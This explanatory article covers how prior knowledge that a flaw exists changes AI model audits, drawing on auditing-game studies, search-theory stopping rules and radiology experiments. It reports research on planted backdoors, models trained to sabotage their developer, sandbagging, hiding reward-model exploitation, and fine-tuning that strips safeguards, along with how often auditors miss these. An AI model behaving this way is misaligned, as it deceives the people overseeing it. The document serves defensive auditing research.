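# How knowing that a flaw exists changes an audit: persistence, stopping and false alarms

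## What does an auditor learn from being told that a flaw exists?

A model audit is an investigation of an AI model for behaviour that ordinary use does not reveal. The auditor may be one person, a team, or another language model with auditing tools. Much of the work is conversation with the model, but auditors may also give it unusual inputs, read the activity inside its network or compare it with an earlier version. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing, the branch that deals with safety, as the investigation of AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. Here, a *flaw* is a hidden behaviour that is harmful or unintended, such as a chatbot slipping one brand of detergent into its advice or an image classifier labelling any picture with a red triangle in the corner as a truck.

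Some audits happen inside the company that trained the model. Others examine an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its outputs. Anyone can download such a model, run it, alter it and look inside, but the download rarely comes with a full history. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, that many organisations get their models from outside vendors or open repositories and see little or none of the training data. The programme therefore concentrated on inspecting finished models. People who study released open-weight models usually do so without being told whether the model has a flaw, which is called *open-ended scrutiny* here.

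An audit that finds nothing is hard to grade, because the model may have no flaw or the auditor may have missed one. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy called the *auditing game*, in which one group prepares models and a second group investigates them without knowing what the first group did. The first group deliberately adds a *planted flaw*, so the second group's findings can be checked against a known answer.

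In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a game of this sort because Anthropic had cited its pre-release audits as evidence that its Claude models were not sabotaging the company. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic openly and mixed them with two benign ones. A human auditor, working with an automated one, correctly identified all five as saboteurs or benign within two hours.

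A *clean model* is one without the kind of flaw the auditor is looking for. It may still have other flaws, even if nobody tampered with it. Reese and colleagues found that models can pick up exploitable weaknesses without an attacker by learning shortcuts, such as an association between cows and grassy backgrounds. The answer key of an auditing game covers only the flaws the organisers put in, so it may omit weaknesses like these.

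### Four things an auditor may hear

Auditors start with different information about whether a flaw exists. *AuditBench* is a collection of 56 language models, each with one planted behaviour. The auditing agent is instructed to identify that behaviour, so it knows there is one to find. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has built test sets for software that detects backdoors. One of them, in its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, contains 144 image classifiers, and according to its published description, half of them have a planted trigger.

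Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, studied a case with no such figure. AI companies let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data, and some customers may use the service to remove safeguards. The auditing agent receives one fine-tuning job, which may be an attack or innocent, and has to rate its risk. When Anthropic audits a Claude model before release, nobody can tell the auditors whether there is a flaw, because nobody knows.

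| What the auditor hears | A concrete audit | What the auditor must work out |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw is certainly present | *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues | Which behaviour the trainers planted |
| A flaw is present with a stated probability | The 144 classifiers from NIST, half of them with a trigger | Whether each classifier has a trigger |
| A flaw may be present | The fine-tuning jobs of Egler and colleagues | How risky the job is, from 0 to 10 |
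| Nothing | Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.5, which Treutlein and colleagues mention | Whether anything is wrong at all |

The rows differ in two quantities. The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of examined models that actually contain a flaw. The *prior* is the probability that an auditor gives to a flaw being present before the search begins. When the base rate is stated, it gives the auditor a prior, so someone who knows only that half of a set is poisoned should start at one half. In the last two rows the auditor has to supply the prior, and two competent people may supply very different ones. Those two rows are also less distinct than they look in the table, because a request to check a model for a particular danger suggests that somebody thinks the danger is worth checking for.

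Whether a model's weights are open does not determine which row applies. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit quirks of the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so, then released it for others to practise on. Anyone can download the model, and anyone who reads the announcement knows that it has a hidden flaw.

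### From "is there a flaw?" to "which flaw is it?"

An auditor who is certain that a flaw exists gives it a prior probability of one, which, unlike even a very high probability, no evidence can lower. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model can have at most one of ten kinds of flaw, all equally likely, and that a check for any one kind never misses. The first auditor knows that a flaw is present. The second thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is clean. Each checks nine of the ten kinds and finds nothing.

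The first auditor began with 10% on each kind of flaw and, after nine checks found nothing, now has 100% on the tenth without having checked for it. The second began with 50% on "clean" and 5% on each kind. That leaves 50 parts for "clean" and 5 for the tenth kind, so this auditor is now about 91% confident that the model is clean. The first auditor therefore knows where to look next, while the second has a fair reason to stop. Real checks miss some flaws, and no auditor has a complete list of possible flaws, so in practice both auditors' beliefs would shift more slowly, but in the same directions.

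An auditor who is told that a flaw exists no longer has to determine whether there is one, only which one it is. In open-ended scrutiny, an auditor can reasonably report "I found nothing, and I think the model is clean", but that conclusion is wrong when a flaw is certain to exist.

### Yes/no detection and forced choice

Psychologists who study how people detect faint signals distinguish two tasks, a distinction that also applies to audits. In one, *yes/no detection*, the auditor examines a single model and declares it flawed or clean. Evidence is usually a matter of degree, so the auditor needs a *decision criterion*, which sets how strong the evidence must be to justify reporting a flaw. A lax criterion produces *false positives*, which are reported flaws that don't exist, and a strict one produces misses.

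Egler and colleagues' agent ends each audit with a risk score between 0 and 10, and the criterion for a verdict is a threshold on that score. They ran the agent on eight kinds of attack and five innocent fine-tuning jobs, with 20 audits of each. In one set-up, the agent could read the training data, question the model and run a standard test of harmful answers. Applying different thresholds to the same audits changed the share of attacks it caught: 1.9% when no false positives were allowed, 35.6% when the allowed false positive rate was 1%, and 58.8% when it was 5%.

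*Forced choice* removes the need for a criterion. The auditor gets two models, knows that exactly one is flawed, and has to pick it. If *s* is the strength of the evidence against a model and *t* is the criterion, an auditor doing yes/no detection reports a flaw when *s* is at least *t*. In forced choice, the auditor picks model A when *s*(A) is greater than *s*(B). A suspicious auditor who adds two points to every score will therefore pick the same model as a trusting one. The two kinds of error also merge, since an auditor who picks the wrong model both misses the flaw and accuses a clean model.

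The scores of Egler and colleagues can also be read in this second way. They report an area of 0.849 under the curve that plots detections against false positives. This is the chance that a randomly drawn audit of an attack scores higher than a randomly drawn audit of an innocent job, with ties counting half. An auditor using the same scores that caught about a third of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate would therefore pick the attack out of a random pair about 85% of the time. Both numbers are valid, but a reader who mistakes the second for the first will think the auditor is far better at judging a single model than it is.

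Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) built an auditing game around a forced choice in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, which the International Conference on Machine Learning lists as *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*. A red team trains two similar models, one only on harmless data and the other on data that includes a hidden harmful behaviour, and makes sure they perform almost equally well on normal tasks. A blue team then has to identify the compromised model.

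In the first round the models were image classifiers, and the compromised one classified any picture with a small red triangle in its corner as a truck. The twins' accuracy on ordinary pictures differed by 0.4% on average. One blue-team method added random noise to the pictures, scored each model on how unusually its accuracy declined, and flagged the one with the higher score. It was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another method compared which pixels each model relied on, again flagged the higher scorer, and got 11 of 15 pairs right. The best method altered pictures slightly in the direction that most increased a model's error. It picked the right twin in 82% of cases but could not reconstruct the red triangle.

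That last detail limits what a correct choice shows, because the blue team could identify the flawed model without being able to say what was wrong with it. Someone who examines a released model can often obtain the version it was fine-tuned from and compare the two, but this is not a forced choice, because it may be that neither is flawed. The auditor therefore again needs a criterion for how much evidence is enough to report a flaw.

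A small experiment in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) shows that an auditor's yes/no verdict can be badly unreliable even when its evidence is good. Wang and Mannby trained a model to write insecure code whenever the prompt suggested that it was working as one of several AI agents. An auditing model then read unlabelled samples of its output and reported a hidden policy in all 10 runs. It also reported one in 9 of 10 runs on a clean model. However, it named the right trigger in 9 of 10 runs on the flawed model and in none on the clean one. The auditor had plainly picked up the difference between the models, but its criterion for saying "yes" was so lax that the answer carried almost no information. The experiment tested only one flawed model and one clean one, so it doesn't establish an error rate.

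### Existence, kind, place and number

An auditor who is told only that a model has a flaw still doesn't know what kind of flaw it is, where it appears or whether there is more than one. Auditors sometimes get those facts too, and the effects of having them are easy to mistake for the effect of knowing that a flaw exists.

An auditor can know what kind of flaw to look for without knowing whether it exists. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blue team looked for models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately underperform on tests. The team did not know which of the five models did this, and the red team had trained some of the clean ones to behave oddly to draw false accusations. To win outright, the blue team's confidence in sandbagging had to be at least 90% for every guilty model and at most 50% for every clean one.

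The twin game is the reverse case because the blue team always knew that one of the two models was compromised and received further information as hints. One hint for the image classifiers gave information about the flaw's location, namely that trucks were over-represented in the poisoned training data. When the blue team restricted its best method to trucks, the method's accuracy rose from 82% to 100%. The noise method's accuracy fell from 58% to 54% with the same hint.

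The language-model rounds were harder. One model produced claims that incurable diseases could be cured, and the blue team found no method that exposed this behaviour properly, even after a hint to ask for stories about cancer patients. Another model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter, which the team discovered only after a very strong hint. Balappanawar and colleagues conclude that effective audits of language models need some information about where the undesired behaviour lies. Their exercise was short and their models small, so the conclusion may not hold for better-equipped auditors. Still, the exercise suggests that telling auditors only that a flaw exists may do little to help them find it.

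An auditor can stop at the first confirmed flaw if they know that exactly one exists, but not if they know only that there is at least one. Either way, the first oddity they find may not be a flaw. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes the practical situation as a fine-tuned model with several unknown behaviours, some harmful and others harmless traits of style. To tell whether an oddity is a flaw, the auditor may have to trace its *root cause*, the feature of training, data or software that produces it.

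Knowing that a flaw exists could change an audit even if the auditor isn't told what kind of flaw it is, where it is or how many there are. It could change the auditor's persistence, which psychologists measure in search experiments as the *quitting threshold*, the amount of fruitless searching a person does before giving up. It could also change the *stopping rule*, the condition under which a search ends without a find. An auditor who may conclude "clean" can stop once that conclusion is likely enough, but one who knows a flaw exists can stop without a find only when time, money or ideas run out.

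Finally, knowing that a flaw exists makes an auditor more tolerant of false positives. If every model in an exercise has a flaw, calling a model flawed is always correct, so an auditor risks little by pursuing or reporting a weak lead. Egler and colleagues name this as a key difference between their problem and the earlier auditing game that inspired it, in which the model was known to be misaligned and the auditors had to find out how. In their problem the model might be harmless, and a false positive would mean accusing a legitimate customer.

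## How long should a search last if the flaw may not be there?

An auditor who may conclude that a model is clean has to decide how long to search without finding a flaw before concluding that. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, worked out how the answer depends on the prior. The paper is about radiologists and airport baggage screeners, but its model of search is general. An object is in one of several places or in none, and a searcher checks the places one by one.

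Write π for the prior and *p* for the share of places the searcher has already covered. Assume for now that all places are equally likely and that the searcher never overlooks the object. The search can then come up empty in two ways. Either the object exists and lies in the part not yet searched, which has probability π(1−*p*), or there is no object, which has probability 1−π. To get the probability that the object exists after a fruitless search, divide π(1−*p*) by the sum of the two:

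(1−*p*)π / [(1−*p*)π + (1−π)] = (1−*p*)π / (1−*p*π)

For the earlier auditor, who started at even odds and checked nine of ten kinds of flaw without finding one, this gives a probability of 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, that a flaw exists. If π = 1, the probability stays at 1 until the search is complete.

As a search keeps finding nothing, the probability that the flaw exists falls slowly at first and steeply at the end. For a searcher who starts at 90%, checking half the places lowers it only to 82%, and checking the rest lowers it to zero. Someone who gives up halfway has therefore learned much less than half of what a full search would have shown.

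Fanshawe asks how much a searcher must cover to bring the probability below 5%. The answer is 52.6% of the places for a prior of 0.1, 94.7% for a prior of 0.5 and 99.4% for a prior of 0.9. Two auditors who insist on the same final confidence can thus disagree widely about when to stop, and both can be right. Stopping halfway through is careless if a flaw is likely, but it may be perfectly reasonable if flaws are rare. (Fanshawe also fitted the formula to the time that radiologists spent on chest X-rays.)

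The formula still holds when some places are more likely than others, as long as *p* weights each place by its prior probability. An auditor who starts with the most plausible flaws can therefore cover a large *p* quickly. Model audits have a harder problem, because calculating *p* requires a list of places to search. An X-ray image covers a fixed area, but a language model accepts an unlimited variety of prompts, and nobody knows what share of its possible flaws an audit has covered. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% probability that a flaw exists, finds nothing, and believes the search has covered 95% of the possibilities when it has covered only 60%. The auditor will put the remaining probability of a flaw at about 5%, when it should be about 29%.

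### When a complete search can miss

Suppose the searcher misses a present object with probability *r* even when looking in the right place. The object goes unfound if it lies outside the searched part, or if it lies inside and the searcher misses it. The probability of this is (1−*p*) + *pr* = 1−*p*(1−*r*). If the searcher raises no false alarms (Fanshawe's full formula allows for those too), the earlier formula still works with *p*(1−*r*) in place of *p*. A complete search with a 20% miss rate is therefore equivalent to a perfect search of 80% of the places.

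Small miss rates matter a great deal when the prior is high. Fanshawe's example has a prior of 0.99 and a miss rate of 1%. After the searcher has looked everywhere and found nothing, the probability that the object is there is still about 50%. With a prior of 0.5, it would be only 1% after the same search.

A miss rate of 1% is far better than AI auditors have managed on planted flaws. The auditing agent of Sheshadri and colleagues, using only ordinary chat with the model, identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. If a model had a 50% chance of having a flaw and one run with that success rate found nothing, the probability of a flaw should fall only to 39%. If runs were independent, it would take seven runs in total, all finding nothing, to bring the probability below 5%. But runs are not independent if some flaws are harder for the agent to find than others, because an agent that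 misses a hard flaw once will probably miss it again.

### When another hour is no longer worth its cost

The 5% limit is arbitrary. A better limit would depend on the value of a find and the effort of searching, but adding effort to Fanshawe's model leads to an odd result. With ten places and even odds that the object is in one of them, the first place has a 5% chance of containing it, while the last has a 9% chance if the other nine were empty. If the first place was worth searching, the last is even more so. A searcher who crosses off equally likely places should therefore search all of them or none.

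Auditors seldom have a list they can cross off. A long investigation of a model partly goes over old ground, and search theorists represent such an effort as *random search*: in every hour, the searcher has the same chance of finding a present object, however long the search has already lasted. Let λ be the rate at which an auditor finds a present flaw, so that the flaw remains hidden for *t* hours with probability e^(−λ*t*). After *t* fruitless hours, the probability that a flaw exists is

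P(*t*) = πe^(−λ*t*) / (1−π + πe^(−λ*t*))

Let a find be worth *V* and an hour of search cost *c*. At time *t* the search brings in λ*V* × P(*t*) per hour on average, so the auditor should continue as long as this is more than *c*, and stop when P(*t*) has fallen to *c*/(λ*V*). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives πe^(−λ*t*)(λ*V*−*c*) = (1−π)*c*. Taking logarithms then gives the stopping time:

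*t*\* = (1/λ) ln[(π/(1−π)) × (λ*V*−*c*)/*c*]

If the formula gives zero or less, the auditor should not start. If λ*V* is no more than *c*, searching is not worthwhile even when a flaw certainly exists.

In an example with invented numbers, an auditor finds a flaw that is present at a rate of 0.05 per hour, or after 20 hours on average. Finding it is worth 1,000 hours of the auditor's time. An hour spent on a model that certainly has a flaw is then worth 50 hours on average, so the auditor should stop when the probability of a flaw drops to 1 in 50, or 2%.

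| Prior | Hours before stopping without a find | Chance of finding a present flaw by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 34 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 78 | 98% |
| 0.99 | 170 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | No finite limit | 100% in the long run |

The chances in the last column also follow from a formula that Kishi and Tatsuno derived in *Adaptive Search and Stop with Uncertain Sensor Capability* (1981). Any searcher who stops when the probability that the object is present falls to γ has an overall probability of (π−γ)/(1−γ) of finding it. Dividing by π gives the chance of finding an object that is there. The formula does not contain λ, so a slow auditor and a fast one who stop at the same γ catch the same share of flaws.

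When an auditor with a prior of 0.1 stops after 34 hours without finding a flaw, the probability that the model has one is 2%, the same as when an auditor who started at even odds stops after 78 hours. If their priors are right, the two clean verdicts are equally trustworthy, even though the first auditor misses 18% of the flaws that are present and the second misses 2%.

Raising the prior from 0.5 to 0.99 more than doubles the length of the search, but the extra 92 hours increase the chance of finding a flaw that is present by only two percentage points. At 0.999 the limit is 216 hours, and it rises without bound as the prior approaches one, because an auditor who is certain the flaw exists never has reason to think the next hour is less likely to reveal it than the last.

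A long search can be worthwhile even when the prior is low, if *V* is large. An auditor with a prior of 0.1 should also search for 78 hours if a find is worth about 8,800 instead of 1,000. *V* can include the harm that a missed flaw would do. Ross (1968) points out in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* that a penalty for stopping without a find has the same effect on the decision as a reward for finding the object.

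All of this assumes that the prior is sound. If 10% of models have flaws but the auditor believes that only 2% do, the auditor won't search at all and will forgo an average net gain of about 50 per model. An auditor who is wrongly certain that a clean model has a flaw will never stop searching it. Mistakes about where to look do less harm, at least in a long search. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) shows that a search plan based on the searcher's own beliefs, even if optimal by those beliefs, may not give the best true chance of detection, but that this chance still approaches one as the search continues. A stopping rule weakens this protection because it can end the search before the searcher reaches the neglected places.

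### What certainty adds in the classic search problems

The rule for *t*\* compares the expected gain from only the next moment of search with its cost. This is safe if a search that has found nothing never becomes more promising as it continues. Tatsuno and Kisi (1982), in *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability* (the same two researchers, with one name spelled differently), prove that this condition holds for random search, even if the searcher doesn't know λ. Their general rule reduces to *t*\* when λ is known.

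Ross studied a search problem in which the prospects can improve. An object is in one of several boxes, each look has a cost, and the searcher may overlook the object even in the right box. Ross proved that the searcher should continue as long as, for at least one box, the chance of finding the object in one look times the reward exceeds the cost of that look. Continuing can also be right when no box meets this condition.

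In Ross's example, the object is in box 1 with probability 0.4 and in box 2 with probability 0.6. Each look costs 50, and finding the object earns 100. A look in box 1 always finds the object if it is there, so it earns 40 on average. A look in box 2 finds the object 65% of the time if it is there, so it earns 39 on average. Either first look loses money on average, but the searcher should still start with box 1, because if it is empty, the object must be in box 2, where each further look earns 65 on average and costs 50.

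That argument depends on knowing that the object exists. If it might be in neither box, finding box 1 empty would be weaker evidence that it is in box 2, and the search might not be worth starting. So knowing that a flaw exists can prolong an audit, and it also makes ruling things out more valuable.

Ross's model can include the possibility that there is no flaw by adding a box in which every look fails. Ross shows that a searcher should keep looking until the object is found if the sum of *c*/(α*R*) over all boxes is below one, where *c* is the cost of a look, α is the chance that a look finds the object if it is in that box, and *R* is the reward. With ten kinds of flaw, checks that cost 1 and succeed half the time, and a reward of 1,000, the sum is 0.02, so the auditor should continue until the flaw is found. Adding a "no flaw" box, where α is zero, makes the sum infinite, so the result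 no longer guarantees that the auditor should continue until a flaw is found.

Iida (1984), in *Optimal Search and Stop in Continuous Search Process*, traces the stopping problem to Chew and then to Ross. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem*, a later paper, includes an "unsearchable" location and a penalty for ending the search unsuccessfully. It shows that, under a condition on the size of the penalty, a searcher with *m* locations can find the best stopping point by planning *m* looks ahead. Iida's own model lets the searcher divide effort continuously among the locations. When all locations carry the same reward, the simple rule works again, and the searcher should stop when the expected reward from a little more search no longer covers its cost. When rewards differ, looking only one moment ahead can again give the wrong stopping point.

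### Easy flaws and hard flaws

The conclusion that an auditor who is certain the flaw exists should never stop searching depends on a single, constant discovery rate, λ. But real flaws differ in how hard they are to find, so if a long search has failed, the flaw is probably not one of the easy ones. The auditor's expected rate of finding it therefore falls with time, even though the rate for each particular flaw stays the same.

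Take an auditor who knows for certain that a flaw exists. Half of all flaws are easy, and the auditor finds them at the earlier rate of 0.05 per hour. The other half are hard, with a rate of 0.0005, or one find in 2,000 hours. The value of a find and the cost of an hour remain 1,000 and 1. After *t* fruitless hours the expected rate is

[0.05e^(−0.05*t*) + 0.0005e^(−0.0005*t*)] / [e^(−0.05*t*) + e^(−0.0005*t*)]

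This rate starts at about 0.025, so the first hour is worth 25. After 40 hours it is 0.0065. After 93 hours it is 0.001, so another hour is worth only what it costs, and the auditor should stop. By then the auditor has had a 52% chance of finding the flaw. An auditor who has not found it is still certain that it exists, and about 99% sure that it is a hard one. Stopping means giving up on a known flaw, so reporting the model as clean would be a mistake.

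With this mixture, an auditor with a prior of 0.1 should search for about 19 hours, one with 0.5 for about 60, and one with 0.99 for about 92. An auditor who is certain that a flaw exists should search for about 93. In the earlier example, knowing that a flaw existed removed a 78-hour limit entirely, but here it extends a 60-hour limit to 93 hours. How much this knowledge should prolong a search therefore depends heavily on what the auditor believes about hard flaws.

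Differences in difficulty alone do not give an auditor who is certain that a flaw exists a reason to stop. Tatsuno and Kisi's rule, which covers any mixture of rates, implies that this auditor has a finite limit only if some flaws have a rate below *c*/*V*, which is 0.001 in this example. If the hard flaws had a rate of 0.002, an hour spent on them would bring in 2 and cost 1, so the auditor should never stop.

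At the other extreme, the auditor's methods may be unable to find some flaws at all. If they cannot find half of them, an auditor who is certain that a flaw exists should stop after 78 hours, the same as an auditor who can find every kind of flaw but gives even odds that there is one. A flaw that the auditor cannot find affects the stopping decision in the same way as no flaw, though it still matters to the people who use the model.

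The flaws planted by Sheshadri and colleagues differ in difficulty. Their agent could use 25,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) per run, not counting its tools' output. Using ordinary chat, it identified a behaviour labelled Animal Welfare in 60 of 64 runs and one labelled Defer to Users in only 17 of 64. If its chance of success was constant over a run, it found the first behaviour about nine times as fast as the second. This figure is rough because the 64 runs cover four differently trained models, and it is well below the hundredfold difference in the invented example.

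The order changed when the agent could also read conversations that Petri, an automated auditing tool, had held with the models. It found Defer to Users in 41 runs and Animal Welfare in 37. So a flaw may be hard to find only with a particular method. An auditor whose expected rate of finding the flaw has fallen should probably try a different method before giving up, since the calculation above assumes that the method stays the same.

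### When auditors don't know how good they are

A mixture of rates can also describe an auditor who does not know how good the search is. According to Kishi and Tatsuno, the 1968 search for the wrecked submarine *Scorpion* taught searchers to allow for this uncertainty. In *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width* (1972), Richardson and Belkin derived a rule for ending an unsuccessful search when the searcher's detection ability is fixed but unknown. When such a search has gone on for a long time without a find, the object may be absent or the searcher may be bad at finding it.

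Kishi and Tatsuno propose scattering the search area with dummies that look the same to the searcher's equipment as the real object. If the searcher keeps finding dummies but not the object, there is good reason to think that the object isn't there. A searcher who finds neither has learned much less, and in one of their illustrations should not stop before finding a dummy.

Dummies save more time when the search has to be more thorough. In an example by Tatsuno and Kisi, the object is present with probability 0.5. If the searcher has to find 99.9% of the objects that are present, dummies reduce the expected search from 13.3 units of time to 4.3. If 87% is enough, they reduce it only from 1.22 to 1.16. Dummies are therefore most useful when a miss would do serious harm. A model auditor would learn little from them about flaws that are much harder to find than the dummies.

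Software that decides when to stop an AI evaluation already exists, but it uses a different criterion. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that repeats test questions until it has measured a model's performance precisely enough. By default, it calculates a range that contains the true success rate with 97% probability and stops when that range is narrower than a limit set by the user. In nine test settings, this reduced the number of planned trials by between 57% and 97%, with nearly the same scores. The rule doesn't account for the probability that a flaw exists or the value of finding one. Precisely measuring zero failures on one set of questions also provides no evidence about a trigger that those questions don't test.

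Pilditch allows for rare events. When a model's measured success rate falls below 1%, the tool multiplies the width of the range by five before comparing it with the limit, so it keeps sampling for longer. This gives some protection against stopping too soon, which is useful on a dangerous task, where even one success could matter. However, the multiplier is a fixed setting and does not depend on how likely or how harmful the rare event would be.

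## Do people search longer when they expect to find something?

People should search longer before giving up when they think there is more likely to be something to find. Psychologists have tested this mostly with *visual search*, in which a person looks for a target among similar items, called distractors, on a screen or in an X-ray image. They usually vary how often a target appears. When targets are rare, people give up sooner on images without one and miss more of the targets that do appear, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in artificial baggage scans. Tools appeared in 1%, 10% or 50% of the scans, and people missed a larger share of them when they were rarer.

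These misses have two main explanations. People who rarely find anything may lower their quitting threshold and stop before they reach the target. They may also adopt a stricter decision criterion and dismiss the target even when they look straight at it. A miss rate alone therefore doesn't show how long people searched.

Participants in visual search experiments usually learn how common targets are by searching many images. An auditor who receives a model with a planted flaw is told in a single sentence, before starting, that a flaw exists. Being told may not affect how long people search in the same way as learning from experience.

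### One sentence of instruction

In *Great expectations*, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) tested how a single sentence affects a visual search. They showed students displays of 25 small grey shapes. The targets were perfect Ts, and the distractors were near-Ts with the crossbar slightly off centre. Half of the targets were dark and easy to spot, while the others were as pale as almost all the distractors. The students clicked on each target they found and pressed the spacebar to move on. If they hadn't pressed it after 15 seconds, the search ended automatically.

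Cox and colleagues told 39 students that each display would have "0, 1, or 2 targets" and told another 45 that each would have "1 or 2 targets". The rest of the procedure was the same for both groups. No display was actually empty; a third had one easy target, a third had one hard target, and a third had one of each. Each student searched 297 displays and, after a short practice round, got no feedback on whether they had missed anything.

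The groups differed most on displays with a single hard target:

| Displays with one hard target | Told "0, 1, or 2" | Told "1 or 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Average search time when the student missed the target | 9.43 s | 13.74 s |
| Targets found | 70.3% | 82.6% |
| Searches that ran into the time limit | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| Displays on which the student clicked a distractor | 3.16% | 5.84% |

The 13.74 seconds probably understates how persistent the second group was, because Cox and colleagues counted every search that reached the time limit as lasting 15 seconds. In that group, 31 of the 45 students never gave up on a hard target before time ran out, compared with only one of the 39 students who thought a display might be empty.

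The sentence lengthened only unsuccessful searches. When students found the single hard target, both groups spent about the same total time on the display, 9.56 seconds in the first group and 9.03 in the second. The extra persistence mattered less for easy targets, since most people find those long before they consider giving up. The first group found 91.0% of single easy targets and the second 94.5%.

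For every 100 displays with a hard target, the group that expected a target found about 12 more targets and clicked on a distractor in about three more displays. Cox and colleagues think the students may have been less strict about what they counted as a target, as well as searching longer. The false clicks alone aren't enough to show that they were less strict, because someone who searches longer examines more distractors and has more chances to mistake one for a target.

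The gap between the groups appeared in the first of the nine blocks of displays and did not close. For the share of hard targets found, the data favoured a constant gap over a changing one by about 17 to 1. Cox and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Students who expected some empty displays gave up early and so found nothing on many displays that had a target, which seemed to confirm their expectation.

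Guided search, a standard theory of visual search, suggests why feedback might have broken this cycle. In this theory, as summarised in *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* (Clarke, Nowakowska and Hunt, 2019), people search longer after making too many errors and speed up when errors are rare. They can do this only if they find out about their errors. The students in this experiment couldn't find out, and an auditor who reports a released model as clean can't either, unless somebody later discovers a flaw in it.

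### No gain on the second target

The more persistent group did no better on displays with two targets. Its students found both targets on 53.1% of these displays, compared with 56.2% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cox and colleagues had built the displays in matched sets, so that the same hard target appeared alone in one display and with an easy target in another. Students who had been told "1 or 2" found the hard target 82.6% of the time when it was alone and 64.9% of the time when it appeared with an easy target. In the other group, the rates were 70.3% and 64.9%.

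This result makes sense because the two instructions differed only on whether a display could have no targets. Once students in either group had found one target, they knew only that there might be another. If auditors behave similarly, telling them that a model has a flaw will keep them searching until they find one but won't help them find a second.

### What the experiment leaves open

Cox and colleagues did not assign students to the two groups at random. They tested the first group in the second half of January 2019 and the second group over the following two weeks, and they had already used the first group's data in another project. The groups may therefore have differed in other ways. An earlier study found that students who volunteer late in a semester search less accurately than those who volunteer early, which would, if anything, have made the second group less accurate.

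The lack of empty displays is a more serious limit for anyone interested in audits. The experiment can't show how often a student who is sure of a target would report one in an empty display. Because every display had a target, the confident students were also right, and the doubtful ones had been misled. An auditor of a released model has good reason to doubt that there is a flaw, so it isn't obvious that this auditor quits too early. The experiment shows that certainty prolongs a search, but not whether the extra time would be worthwhile if many displays were empty.

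Another kind of experiment also suggests that people are more persistent when they know there is a target. Clarke and colleagues describe work by Dukewich and Klein, who compared asking people whether a target was present with asking where or what it was, which implies that there is one. Searches generally take longer when a display has more items, but the increase was smaller when people had to say whether a target was present. According to Clarke and colleagues, this was probably because people gave up early on crowded displays, rather than because they searched more efficiently. When people knew there was a target to locate or identify, their error rate stayed about the same however crowded the display was.

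### Radiologists who were told what to expect

Professionals also search longer when they expect more targets. *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* (Reed, Ryan and colleagues) and *Can prevalence expectations drive radiologists' behavior?* (Reed, Chow and colleagues) each tested 22 experienced radiologists on 30 chest X-rays. Fifteen of the X-rays were abnormal, but the researchers announced beforehand that 9, 15 or 22 would be. The table below gives the average time radiologists spent on a normal X-ray and Fanshawe's estimate of how much of the image they had searched when they stopped. The studies appear in the order Fanshawe lists them.

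| Abnormal images announced | Time per normal image | Estimated share searched |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 30 | 10.3 s and 8.5 s | 56% and 45% |
| 15 of 30 | 14.9 s and 14.5 s | 81% and 77% |
| 22 of 30 | 17.1 s and 18.3 s | 93% and 97% |

Fanshawe used only normal images because finding a lesion usually ends a search early. Radiologists who expected the largest number of abnormal images spent roughly twice as long on each image as those who expected the fewest, although the images were the same.

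Nobody measured how much of each image the radiologists had searched, so Fanshawe inferred it from the search times, using his formula for the probability that a target exists after a fruitless search. He assumed that radiologists take the announced number as their prior and update it according to the formula, that they stop at the same probability whatever number they heard, and that they search the image at a steady rate. To simplify the calculation, he also assumed that they never overlook a lesion in a part of the image they have searched. Under these assumptions, he concludes, the times in both studies fit radiologists who stop once the probability of a lesion has dropped to just below 20%.

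The times for any two of the announced numbers of abnormal images are enough to calculate a stopping point, so the third serves as a check. In the first study listed, the times for 9 and 15 give a stopping point of about 16%, and the time for 22 gives nearly the same. In the other study, the times for 9 and 15 give about 19%, but radiologists who expected 22 seem to have continued until the probability was below 10%. This difference amounts to only about one extra second per image, at a stage when the probability is falling steeply.

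It seems safer to treat the fit as a description of how search times vary with the announced number than as a measurement of what the radiologists believed. Taken literally, a stopping point near 20% would mean that experienced radiologists passed an image as normal while thinking it had almost a one in five chance of containing a lesion, which is hard to believe. Rules other than Fanshawe's would also make people search longer when they expect more targets.

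Longer searches did not clearly make the radiologists more accurate. Reed and colleagues had predicted more false positives when they announced many abnormal images and more misses when they announced few. Their results did not support this prediction, according to a quote from them in the trade publication Health Imaging (*Radiologists accuracy unaffected by expected findings*). In a later study, *Does Expectation of Abnormality Affect the Search Pattern of Radiologists*, Littlefair, Brennan and Reed again found that radiologists searched chest images for significantly longer when they expected many abnormalities than when they expected few. *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016) used patients' clinical histories to raise the expectations of some of its 33 radiologists, and found that this led to overcall, which means reporting abnormalities that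 aren't there.

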